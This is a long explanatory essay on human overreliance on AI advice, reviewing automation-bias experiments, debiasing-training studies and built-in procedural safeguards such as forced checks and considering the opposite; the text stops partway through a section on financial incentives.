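# Individual vigilance and built-in safeguards against overreliance on AI

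## What overreliance is and the two ways to guard against it

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's advice when the advice is wrong. A doctor who follows a program's mistaken diagnosis overrelies on it, and so does a programmer who accepts suggested code with a security hole. The opposite failure, underreliance, means rejecting advice that is right. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described both failures in automation generally, calling overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of machines that would have helped "disuse".

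There are two broad ways to protect people from wrong advice. One is to make the person more watchful, through warnings, courses and training in skepticism. The other is to change the tool or the procedure so that somebody checks the advice whether or not the user doubts it.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews overreliance on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. In one case it describes, lawyers filed a court brief citing six precedents, unaware that a model had invented them. To gauge how common overreliance is, the researchers had three language models label 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. All three models labeled 147 reports, about 11 percent, as overreliance. The figure is rough, since one researcher labeled a sample of 100 reports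 by hand and agreed with the models on 78, and it excludes wrong answers that nobody noticed.

### Counting good and bad reliance

A person can rely on advice without trusting it, or trust it without relying on it, because reliance is a behavior and trust is a feeling. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank advisor but still decides that following the advice is the best option. A survey about trust therefore cannot show how much people overrely. To measure that, researchers have to check both whether the user followed the advice and whether the advice was right, which gives four cases.

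| | User accepts the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance. Rate: right advice accepted ÷ all right advice | Underreliance. Rate: right advice rejected ÷ all right advice |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance. Rate: wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice | Appropriate reliance. Rate: wrong advice rejected ÷ all wrong advice |

The two rates in each row add up to 100 percent, so one rate from each row is enough to describe a user. A rate from only one row is not enough, and neither is the share of final answers that are correct.

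Take 100 yes-or-no decisions and an AI that is right on 90 of them. With only two options, a user who rejects wrong advice lands on the right answer, and a user who rejects right advice lands on the wrong one. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, do the same sums for an AI that is right seven times in ten. Here are four imaginary users of the more accurate system:

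| User | Right advice rejected (of 90) | Wrong advice rejected (of 10) | Final answers right | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90 | 100% | 0% |
| Rejects 20 answers at random (expected result) | 18 | 2 | 74 | 80% | 20% |
| Suspicious, with a fair eye for errors | 12 | 6 | 84 | 40% | 13% |
| Suspicious, with a good eye for errors | 3 | 6 | 93 | 40% | 3% |

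The user who accepts everything gets 90 answers right and catches no errors. An employer who looked only at the score would prefer this user to the third one, who caught six errors out of ten. Random skepticism does worst. Schoeffer et al. make the general point in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that when people cannot tell right advice from wrong, following more of it raises their expected accuracy.

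To score above 90, a user has to reject more wrong answers than right ones. There are nine right answers for every wrong one, so the user must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI is right 99 times in 100, that factor rises to 99.

The last two users in the table let the same number of errors through, but one gets nine more answers right than the other. The difference comes from discrimination, meaning how well a user tells right advice from wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a formal way to separate losses from poor discrimination from losses due to following the advice too often or too seldom overall.

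A user who accepts every AI answer is not always doing something wrong. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an AI's errors fall at random, with no pattern a person could spot, anyone less accurate than the AI should accept every answer. Some earlier researchers on automation defined appropriate reliance this way, as whatever behavior gives the best joint result. The definition in the first table is stricter. It applies to each case separately, so ten accepted errors count as ten failures even if nobody could have caught them. An overreliance rate therefore measures how many errors got through, without showing whether the user was careless.

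Published overreliance rates do not always use the same denominator. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used roughly the four-way count above. Another ten used a method from Schemmer and colleagues, in which participants first answer alone and the only cases counted are those where the AI then disagrees with them. If a user and an AI both start with the same wrong answer and the user keeps it, the four-way count records overreliance, but the second method excludes the case because the AI did not disagree with the user.

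A second quirk, which matters more for judging remedies, is that participants in 20 of the 22 experiments gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Answering first makes people think, so it mildly protects against overreliance, and Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions with AI don't include this step. The laboratory rates may well understate how often people overrely on AI in everyday work.

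All of these rates also require a known correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a language model's reply can be partly right, that people use only some of it, and that advice on a career or a relationship has no agreed correct answer. They suggest judging such cases by whether the person who followed the advice got what they wanted, perhaps weeks later. Few experiments have done this, so the evidence on both remedies comes mostly from tasks with a definite right answer.

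### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. It produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, in effect taking the lack of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. Omissions are easy to overlook in a table of accepted and rejected advice, since the machine gave no advice to accept or reject.

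Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in an experiment published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), it was the first study to directly compare cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, gives the details.

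Eighty undergraduates flew eight short trials on a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on the map, and press other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told this half that the gauges and the map were always accurate but the aid was not. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and for six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

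Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 percent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 percent. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65 percent. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

The aided students still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the unaided students. But more than half of the aided students' errors fell on the 12 events where the aid failed. In both respects they resemble the user who accepts everything, though they are less extreme. One could argue from these figures that the aid was worth having.

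These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to prevent overreliance by telling people that machines make mistakes. The students had been told this. Asked afterwards, they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82 percent when it was really 94 percent, yet they had followed most of its wrong directives.

They were students earning course credit, with several things to do at once and about ten seconds to react to a gauge, but professional pilots behaved in much the same way. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which pilots received a false engine fire warning. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a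 fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Skitka offered several explanations for this behavior. People choose whatever takes the least mental effort. They also work less hard in a group than alone, and they may treat the computer as another member of the group and hand it part of the responsibility. They may also defer to it as an authority that knows more than they do. Her data give some support to the responsibility explanation. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the tasks also followed more of its wrong directives, with a correlation of 0.66. But the 39 respondents filled in the questionnaire after the flights, so some may simply have been describing what they had just done.

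The cause of overreliance matters because it determines the remedy. Someone who never looked at the gauge needs a reason to look, but more looking will not help someone who looked and decided that the computer must know better. Alberdi et al., writing about computer aids in health care, warn that the word "over-reliance" can hide these differences, and that the usual responses, training and new procedures, do not address all of the causes.

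### What sets off the check

Individual vigilance depends on the user noticing, unprompted, that advice may be wrong. A built-in safeguard is a feature of the tool, the procedure or the rules that triggers a check whether or not the user thinks of it. A simple way to tell them apart is to ask whether a check would still happen if the user suspected nothing.

A course in AI literacy helps only if people remember what it taught at the right moment. The course may have ended months ago, and the problem in front of them may look nothing like the examples in class. By contrast, a hospital system that blocks a prescription until a second person confirms the dose requires the check every time, even when everyone is sure that the dose is fine.

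Most real measures fall somewhere between these two:

- **Warnings.** A line under the chat window saying that the system can make mistakes is part of the product, and every user gets it. But no check follows unless the reader becomes suspicious of a particular answer. For this reason a warning belongs with vigilance, even though a company builds it in.
- **Expressions of doubt by the AI.** A model that marks a particular answer as uncertain gives more help than a general warning, because it tells the user where to look. The user still has to do the looking, and the mark is useful only if the model's doubts track its errors.
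- **Incentives.** A bonus for correct answers, or a penalty for wrong ones, applies whether or not the user is thinking about AI errors. What it changes is the user's motive for being careful. It works through vigilance, and it cannot help a person who is trying hard and sees nothing amiss.
- **Forced delays and other forms of cognitive forcing.** Cognitive forcing means a step at the moment of decision that makes the user think before accepting an answer. The tool might hold its answer back for half a minute, or ask for the user's own answer first. The pause comes regardless of what the user suspects, so the trigger is built in. What the user does with the pause is another matter, and some people will look out of the window.
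- **Second opinions.** Everything depends on who asks for them. If the user has to request one, the request requires suspicion, and the measure belongs with vigilance. If a second person or a second AI system reviews every case automatically, it is a built-in safeguard, although the user may still have to settle the disagreements. It also does little good when both advisors tend to make the same mistakes.

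Ibrahim and colleagues sort remedies differently, by whether they change the model, the system around it, or the user. This is a sensible way to divide the work between engineers and teachers, but it groups disclaimers with cognitive forcing as changes to the system, and the two are likely to fail in different ways. A disclaimer stops helping when wrong answers look convincing, while people can learn to click through a forced step, which also takes up time on every decision, even when the AI was right.

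None of this shows that built-in measures work better, and they did not do better in an early experiment that tried both kinds together. Skitka tested 144 students on the same simulator with the same sort of aid. Some worked alone and others in pairs, with the second student as co-pilot. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive. The experimenters also varied the training. One group learned that they could check the aid's directives, a second learned that they must, and a third learned about errors of commission and omission and how to avoid them.

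Neither the co-pilot nor the word "Verify" made a measurable difference, but the lesson about errors reduced how often students followed wrong directives. Students who had that lesson followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.31 for those taught that they must check and 3.84 for those taught only that they could. The lesson had no effect on omissions.

This appears to favor vigilance, but the lesson came minutes before the test and covered the same task, so we can infer little from the result about what people would remember a month later. Even after the lesson, students followed more than two out of every five wrong directives. The built-in measures were also weak. "Verify" was a word on a screen that anyone could ignore, and it passes the test above no better than a warning does. The co-pilots shared responsibility for watching the instruments but also had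 75 multiplication problems to solve, and no rule made them confirm a directive before the pilot acted on it. The experiment did not include a safeguard that blocked the action until someone had looked at the gauge.

### What a good remedy would have to do

A drop in the number of wrong answers people accept is not enough to measure success, because a user who rejected every answer, including the correct ones, would have an overreliance rate of zero.

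So a remedy also has to keep people accepting right answers. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that simply gave recommendations with one that played devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. Overreliance is also not always the larger problem. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where teams of people answered questions with AI help, wrong advice misled the teams 1.7 percent of the time when they had started out correct, while they missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to gain from correct advice. Many experimenters do not report both problems. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance as such and only eight measured underreliance.

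It also matters whether the effect lasts. For training, this includes transfer, which means applying a skill to problems and settings unlike those of the training. For a built-in step, it means that people still take the step seriously the five-hundredth time. There is little evidence on this. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies measure reliance in one-off interactions, and that 20 of the 22 studies recruited novices, mostly crowd workers, who had no particular stake in the task.

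The last measure is the time and effort each decision takes. In the earlier example of an AI that is right 90 times in 100, suppose that a check takes one minute and catches six of the ten errors. Checking everything takes 100 minutes, or about 17 minutes for each error caught. That is worth doing to catch a wrong drug dose, but not a wrong restaurant tip. If the AI improves until it is right 99 times in 100, and the check still catches 60 percent of errors, catching each error takes nearly three hours of checking.

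## What decades of training people out of bias achieved

Psychologists have been trying to train people out of bad judgment since the 1970s. A bias is an error in a predictable direction, and debiasing is any attempt to reduce one. Automation bias is one such error, so a course that teaches people to doubt an AI system is a recent example of debiasing. We can learn from the earlier research whether people keep using what they were taught, and whether they use it on problems that look nothing like those in the lesson.

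### The first attempts

Fischhoff (1982), in *Debiasing*, reviewed efforts to reduce hindsight bias and overconfidence. Hindsight bias is the feeling, once the outcome is known, that one could have predicted it. Overconfidence is being wrong more often than one expects to be. Fischhoff also distinguished between blaming a bias on the person and blaming it on the task. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) explain that those who blame the person treat the situation as more or less fixed and offer people training, knowledge and tools to cope with it.

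For people who take that route, Fischhoff described four methods, each more demanding than the last:

1. Warn people that the bias exists.
2. Tell them in which direction it pushes their judgment.
3. Give them feedback on their own answers.
4. Train them at length, with feedback, coaching and strategies for avoiding the error.

Warnings did not prevent overconfidence. *A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978) reports eight experiments on how confident people are in their own judgments. Almost all the participants were overconfident, even when the experimenters warned them that the tasks were hard.

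Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein report in *Categorical Confidence* that few other methods reduced overconfidence either. They suspected that the successful ones had merely hinted to people which way to move their answers. Suppose someone answers 20 questions, says she is 90 percent sure each time, and gets 15 right. If an instructor tells her to be less sure, she may start saying "75 percent", which matches her success rate, but still not know which five answers are wrong. Similarly, a general warning about AI can make users more suspicious without making them better at finding its errors.

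Training helped in some fields. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) lists weather forecasting, firefighting and chess, where experts learn to recognize patterns and choose a response. But the skill tended not to carry over beyond the tasks people had trained on. Weather forecasters judge the chance of rain very well, though they are overconfident about general knowledge. Doctors, like patients without medical training, change their preference between two treatments when they see death rates instead of the equivalent survival rates. Philosophers trained in logic contradict themselves on pairs of similar moral dilemmas as much as other academics do.

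The transfer problem is that people learn a rule in one setting but fail to use it in another where it fits just as well, often because they do not see that the two problems have the same structure. Partly because of such failures, many researchers and policy makers gave up on training and turned to incentives and to changing how they presented choices.

### Statistics lessons that carried over

The best early evidence for transfer came from Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*. They taught the law of large numbers, the principle that a large random sample is a better guide to the whole than a small one. In their first experiment, 347 adults and high school students from suburban New Jersey answered written questions about everyday situations. In one, a traveler plays two slot machines for a few minutes each and decides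 that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which pays better. A good answer notes that a few minutes of play is weak evidence.

Some participants first had a 25-minute lesson. They read four pages about sampling, watched the experimenter draw gumballs from an urn in samples of 1, 4 and 25, and studied three worked examples. They then used statistical reasoning in 64 percent of their answers, compared with 42 percent for people who had no lesson. Of the statistical answers, 71 percent were correct in the trained group, compared with 54 percent in the untrained group. Another group read only a one-sentence statement of the law of large numbers and a brief example. They used statistical reasoning in 44 percent of their answers, which is no real improvement over having no lesson.

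The lesson might have made people complain about small samples everywhere, so Fong and colleagues tested people on seven problems in which that complaint would be mistaken. On four, the lesson made no noticeable difference. On the other three, the share of people who wrongly called the sample too small rose from about 10 percent to about 16 percent. This is the same kind of error as underreliance on AI, and here the increase was small.

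A second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, varied the examples in the lesson. One group studied lotteries and other obvious games of chance, a second studied measurable things such as sports results, and a third studied matters of taste, such as choosing a college. All three groups improved on all three kinds of problem, and none did especially well on the kind it had studied. But the test came straight after the lesson, and Fong and colleagues acknowledged that this almost certainly helped, since the rule was still fresh in everyone's mind. In the first experiment, the instructions had also told trained participants that the law of large numbers might be useful.

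To remove these hints, the researchers telephoned students at home. The 193 students, all men taking an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan, thought they were answering an opinion survey about sports. An interviewer called half of them in the first week of the course and the other half in the last week. One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse the following season. The statistical answer is that an exceptional season is partly luck, which seldom repeats. The share of students who gave this kind of answer rose from 16 percent in the first week to 37 percent in the last. On a question about early-season batting averages, it rose from 50 to 70 percent. The course made no difference on two other questions, and the researchers could not explain why.

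So training can transfer without a reminder, at least on some questions. But this took a semester of teaching, and the students were still taking the course when they got the phone call. Even then, 63 percent of them missed the statistical point about the rookie.

Longer education may do more. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett found large effects from graduate programs in psychology and medicine. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes a comparison of undergraduates in which social science students improved more in statistical reasoning between their first and last years than students in the humanities or natural sciences. These results are encouraging for universities but less useful to an employer who has an afternoon to prepare staff for a new AI tool.

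### A game against a video

Morewedge and colleagues asked whether a single short session could have a lasting effect. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence services, funded the work. The agency had a practical interest because a presidential commission had concluded that, before the Iraq war, analysts discounted evidence that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

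The team ran two experiments in Pittsburgh. In each one, every participant either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour. The first experiment covered these biases:

- **Confirmation bias:** looking for evidence that fits what one already believes, and reading evidence that way.
- **Fundamental attribution error:** explaining people's behavior by their character when their situation explains it better.
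- **Bias blind spot:** seeing oneself as less biased than other people.

The second experiment used a new video and a new game to cover three others:

- **Anchoring:** giving too much weight to the first number or fact one meets.
- **Social projection:** assuming that other people think and feel as one does oneself.
- **Overreliance on representativeness:** judging how likely something is by how typical it looks. ("Overreliance" here has nothing to do with machines.)

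In the videos, a narrator defined each bias, actors demonstrated it, and the narrator suggested ways to avoid it, such as considering other explanations. In the first game, players searched for a missing neighbor and had to make decisions based on little evidence. At the end of each level, on-screen experts explained the biases. The players then saw how biased their own decisions had been and did practice problems with immediate feedback. The games therefore used all four of Fischhoff's methods, while the videos left out feedback and coaching.

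The first experiment had laboratory results from 243 people, and the second from 238. Of these, 196 and 192 respectively completed an online follow-up two or three months later. The researchers scored each person's bias from 0 to 100 each time, using different but equivalent questions. The table shows the average fall in bias from the test before training.

| | Game, right after | Game, at follow-up | Video, right after | Video, at follow-up |
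|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** (follow-up after 8 weeks) | 46% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
| **Second experiment** (follow-up after 12 weeks) | 32% | 24% | 26% | 19% |

Most of the improvement lasted. The game reduced bias clearly more than the video in the first experiment and by a smaller margin in the second, where the difference was only marginal three months later. The video worked just as well as the game against anchoring, but its effect on social projection had nearly disappeared after three months, while the game still had a moderate one.

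The researchers also tested whether people could recognize and name the biases in written examples, and the video improved this skill more than the game did. In the first experiment, viewers' scores rose from 35 to 69 immediately after training, while players' scores rose from 36 to 59. Yet the viewers' own judgments stayed more biased than the players'. People can learn to spot an error in an example and still make it themselves, so a quiz at the end of a course is a poor measure of how much their judgment has changed.

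Morewedge and colleagues credit the game's advantage over the video to practice and personal feedback, but say more research is needed to show exactly why it worked better. The game was also longer and taught rules of logic and statistics that the video didn't. The extra rules could explain some of the advantage, but the extra length probably doesn't, since half of the players in the first experiment played only one of the three levels and the researchers found no significant difference between them and the other players in how far their bias fell.

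A bigger weakness is that neither experiment had a group without training, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test for the second or third time. This does not affect the comparison between game and video, because both groups took the same tests, but the percentages in the table may overstate the effect of training. The participants also knew they were taking a test. Even the follow-up began with an emailed link from the researchers who had trained them, which was a clear reminder of the training.

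Still, the training showed some sign of transfer. The tests contained six types of question about confirmation bias, and the game taught only three. Two months later, players did about as well on the untaught types as on the taught ones.

### The bias blind spot

People generally notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. This bias blind spot is a particular problem for remedies that depend on people watching their own thinking. Someone who hears that users trust AI too much can agree and still see no reason to recheck an answer, because the warning seems to be about other users. Similarly, the students in Skitka's flight simulator doubted the machine without coming to doubt their own use of it.

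Teaching people that the blind spot exists may not be enough to remove it. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* cites an older argument that decision makers may not recognize their own fallibility until they confront it directly. This would help to explain why the game did better than the video. Players who have just seen their own results can't think, "I wouldn't have done that," as viewers can when they watch an actor jump to a conclusion.

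The figures from the first Pittsburgh experiment fit this account. Researchers often express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The game reduced the blind spot by 0.98 standard deviations immediately and by 0.89 two months later. The video reduced it by 0.49 both times.

It is less clear whether these reductions lead to better decisions. The scale records how biased people say they are compared with their peers. After an hour of hearing that everyone is biased, a person may give a humbler answer and still decide exactly as before. If people do see others' errors more easily than their own, that is a reason to have someone else do the checking.

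### A test that nobody announced

Training needed a test that included an untrained comparison group and gave participants no hint that anyone was measuring bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) came close to running one in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They offered the first Pittsburgh game, about the missing neighbor, to graduate students at the business school HEC Paris. They told the students only that the game could improve their managerial decision making, and nearly all of them signed up for one of the sessions, which were spread over 20 days.

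Separately, the students solved a business case in one of their regular courses. Different staff ran the case and the training, the syllabus did not mention the case, and nobody connected it with the game. Because the training dates varied, some students had already played the game when they worked on the case and others had not. After excluding 26 people who might have seen the case before, the researchers had 182 trained and 108 untrained students.

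In the case, the student runs a motor racing team on a cold day. The team can race, at the risk of an expensive engine failure, or withdraw and accept a certain loss. The case is a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The story and the payoffs make racing look attractive. One chart shows past engine failures at different temperatures, which seems inconclusive on its own. A second chart shows the races without failures. Anyone who combines the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in this cold, so withdrawing is the better choice.

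Of the untrained students, 72.2 percent chose to race. Of the trained students, 58.8 percent did.

Two figures for this result are in circulation. In early copies of the paper, including the accepted manuscript, *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, trained students are reported as 29 percent less likely to choose the inferior option. In the abstract now on the publisher's site, titled *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, the figure is 19 percent. The lower figure is correct, because the drop from 72.2 to 58.8 percent is 13.4 percentage points, or 19 percent of 72.2. The old figure still appears in, for instance, *Rewiring decision-making*, a popular article by the same researchers, Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti (2024).

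The game changed the decisions of about 13 in every 100 students, but most of the trained students still made the wrong choice.

Students picked their own training dates, so the better decision makers may have signed up earlier. The trained group scored a little higher on a short test of the tendency to think twice about an obvious answer. But the effect remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for those scores, grades and admission test results. It also remained among students who had played within three days before or after the case, with 48 percent of the trained students choosing to race, compared with 73 percent of the untrained students.

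It is less clear how long the effect lasted. Among students who had trained up to 11 days before the case, 56.8 percent raced, compared with 63.2 percent of the 57 who had trained six or seven weeks before. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups and took this as a sign that the effect lasts, but the groups are too small to settle the question. The gap between the 57 early trainees and the untrained students is only nine points, which could easily be due to chance. The figures for training within three days, within 11 days and after six weeks (48, 57 and 63 percent) look more like a fading effect than a stable one, although this too could be chance.

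It is unclear whether the training improved students' judgment or only made them more cautious. In the written justifications required of all students, those who had been trained gave fewer arguments for racing, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07. They did not give significantly more arguments against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature, the fact on which the right decision depended. Sellier and colleagues interpret this as a weakening of confirmation bias, but note that people may write down reasons they thought of only after deciding. The same pattern would appear if the game had just made people warier of whatever option looked attractive. The researchers tested whether lower confidence explained the result and found that it did not. But withdrawing was the right answer for everyone, so a student who had become more cautious in general would have appeared to reason better.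 Testing the students on a second case, in which racing was the right choice, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

Even with these doubts, this is one of the more convincing results in the field. Few trainers have hidden the test this well.

### What 54 trials add up to

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases among students* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomized trials of debiasing in education, with 10,941 participants. The main estimate combines 160 results from 41 of these trials, comparing students who had the training with those who did not. The average effect was g = 0.26 (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

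The effect size g is the gap between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.26 puts the average trained student ahead of about 60 percent of untrained students, compared with 50 percent if training had no effect. If half of the untrained students gave the biased answer to a question, about 40 percent of the trained students would still give it. Across the confidence interval, that figure ranges from about 35 to 44 percent.

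So training helps a little, on average, on the tasks it targets, and even this may overstate the benefit. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias, here meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort the result. They also saw some risk of publication bias, which arises when successful trials are published more often than failures and raises the average effect. They left open whether students use what they learned outside the classroom.

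The Paris result fits this average well. By a standard conversion, the difference between 72.2 and 58.8 percent is an effect of about 0.33 standard deviations. In Pittsburgh, the same game had reduced confirmation bias by 1.09 standard deviations right after training and by 0.58 two months later. However, the Pittsburgh figures compared players before and after training on tests they knew were tests, while the Paris study had an untrained group and a disguised task. The measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but it would be unwise to expect effects as large as Pittsburgh's in everyday work.

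The two sources disagree about representativeness. Swaryandini and colleagues found it to be among the biases that were hard to overcome, but in the second Pittsburgh experiment it showed the largest improvement, which was still more than one standard deviation after three months. The lack of a control group may account for part of this. The Pittsburgh training also included the specific statistical rules needed for such questions, which may have contributed.

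### Whether the world gives a cue

The best-known doubt about training came from Daniel Kahneman, the Nobel laureate who helped found the study of cognitive bias. In a 2018 interview that Sellier and colleagues quote, he allowed that very long training might enable people to cue their own reasoning. But "unfortunately, the world doesn't provide cues," he said, and most people forget the rules in the heat of an argument. A manager in a meeting doesn't get the cue to look for bias that a student gets from taking part in an experiment on it.

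Theory supports the objection. Ferreira and Garcia Marques (2006) distinguish quick judgments from reasoning by rules. A quick judgment starts whenever a situation looks familiar enough. People use a rule only if they recognize that it applies and have the mental capacity and motivation to use it.

Fong and colleagues had shown how much the recognition matters. They asked people why a traveling businesswoman who returns to a restaurant after an excellent first meal is usually disappointed. The statistical answer is that one meal is a small sample and she probably came on a good night. Among students who had never taken statistics, 5 percent gave this kind of answer. Other students read a version in which a businessman in Japan can't read the menu and chooses his dish by dropping a pencil on it. With that hint of randomness, the figure rose to 50 percent. The students who gave statistical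 answers already had the idea, but most of them needed a cue to think of it.

The same experiment also offers some support for training. In a group of laboratory scientists, nearly all with doctorates and years of statistical training, 80 percent gave a statistical answer without a hint. Almost 80 percent of their statistical answers were good, compared with 10 percent of the untrained students' answers, and the pencil cue made no difference to quality. So a cue can remind people of a rule, but it does not teach them to apply it well. The scientists surely differed from the students in other ways too, so training cannot explain all of the difference in their answers.

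Sellier and colleagues answer Kahneman with the Paris experiment, where training changed a decision although nobody had mentioned bias. They admit that it is a single field experiment and needs repeating in other areas. Truong (2022) offers some support from a much narrower task, the Linda problem. People read a description of a woman and often judge two facts about her to be more likely together than one of them alone, which is impossible. Training with Venn diagrams, the overlapping circles that show how groups relate, carried over to new problems even when Truong hid its purpose from participants.

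These results and the telephone survey are evidence against Kahneman's claim if he meant that training never works without a reminder. His claim is better supported if he meant that training usually fails. After a semester of statistics, 63 percent of the students in the survey did not think of chance when they heard about the rookie, and 59 percent of the students in Paris who had trained with the game still chose to race.

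The tests also put less pressure on students than most real decisions would. A business case is a kind of cue, since students receive it in a classroom, with charts and an instruction to justify their answer. No one was arguing with them or waiting for them to act. Evidence from work under pressure is scarce. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of emergency treatment before patients reach the hospital, found that education and training were the most commonly proposed remedies for bias, but found no evidence on whether they work.

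Wrong answers from an AI system also usually come without a cue, in the same format and assured tone as the right ones. The pilots in the simulator had at least heard a reminder before the flight, but nearly all of them still shut down a healthy engine when they got a false fire warning.

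## Changing the procedure instead of the person

If people forget a rule when they need it, one answer is to build the rule into the procedure they follow. A form can include the question a well-trained person would have asked, a surgical team can pause to go through a checklist, and a pension scheme can enroll everyone who doesn't opt out. These measures have a better reputation than training because they seem to rely less on people's memory and character.

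There is little direct evidence for ranking structural measures above training. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments on reducing bias. Training, warnings or feedback were tested in 32, changes to how a choice was presented in 62, and a combination of the two in six. None compared one approach directly with the other. The experiments on presentation were much larger, with an average of 2,254 participants against 232, and more of them took place in the field. Structural measures have therefore had more realistic tests, but ranking them above training means comparing results from different tasks and different people.

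### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, traced several biases to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, a failing Francis Bacon had noticed centuries earlier. They tested a remedy in two experiments on forms of confirmation bias. In one, participants judged new evidence on the death penalty. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion.

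In the other experiment, participants tested an impression of someone's personality. Lord and colleagues also tried to get the same effect without an instruction, using materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the appeal to fairness did. The appeal made it more obvious what the experimenters hoped to see, so participants' wish to please them can't easily explain the difference.

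A more likely reason is the bias blind spot. Someone who thinks an unwelcome study is sloppy can, when told to be unbiased, reread her criticisms and find them all reasonable. If she is told instead to imagine the same methods producing the result she wanted, she may realize that she would have overlooked the small sample. She doesn't have to be modest or skeptical by nature to make that comparison.

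In this sense, considering the opposite is a procedure rather than a trait. Whether it is also a built-in safeguard depends on whether the decision-maker has to remember to do it. Fasolo and colleagues class it with training because people usually learn it as a strategy and must then apply it themselves. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests asking parole board members during the hearing why the opposite decision might be right. The question would then come up in every case, including those where the board has no doubts.

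The method has worked on several other biases. Listing reasons why an answer might be wrong reduced overconfidence about trivia. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that an anchor influenced experts less after they had listed arguments against it. In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task*, participants who had learned to think in opposites were better at working out a hidden rule. Many people fail this puzzle because they test only examples that fit their first guess. Results were mixed in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*. Among participants who started from a high anchor, considering the opposite lowered the average rating of a supplier's cost from 6.21 to 5.75 but made no clear difference to the rating of its service.

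It is also unclear how the method works. People may average their first answer with its opposite, or they may become less sure and move toward the middle. Either would improve many numerical estimates, but may not help someone decide whether to accept a piece of advice, because that choice has no middle option. People may instead judge each outcome by how easily they can imagine it, which would help them only when the truth is easy to imagine.

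Some evidence supports that last limit. In an experiment on whether risk-taking makes people better firefighters, participants who had to explain two possible answers interpreted the evidence more accurately than those who explained one. A follow-up found no benefit when the second answer was implausible. So the method may fail where people need it most, when a wrong answer looks so convincing that no alternative seems worth considering.

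### Money and accountability

Asking people to consider the opposite gives them a specific method. Incentives and accountability motivate them to try harder, so they help only when more effort would improve their judgment.

*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied how much participants could earn by performing well. The most common result was no change in average performance, though higher pay often made performance less variable. Introducing a small payment made a difference more often than raising a small payment to a large one.

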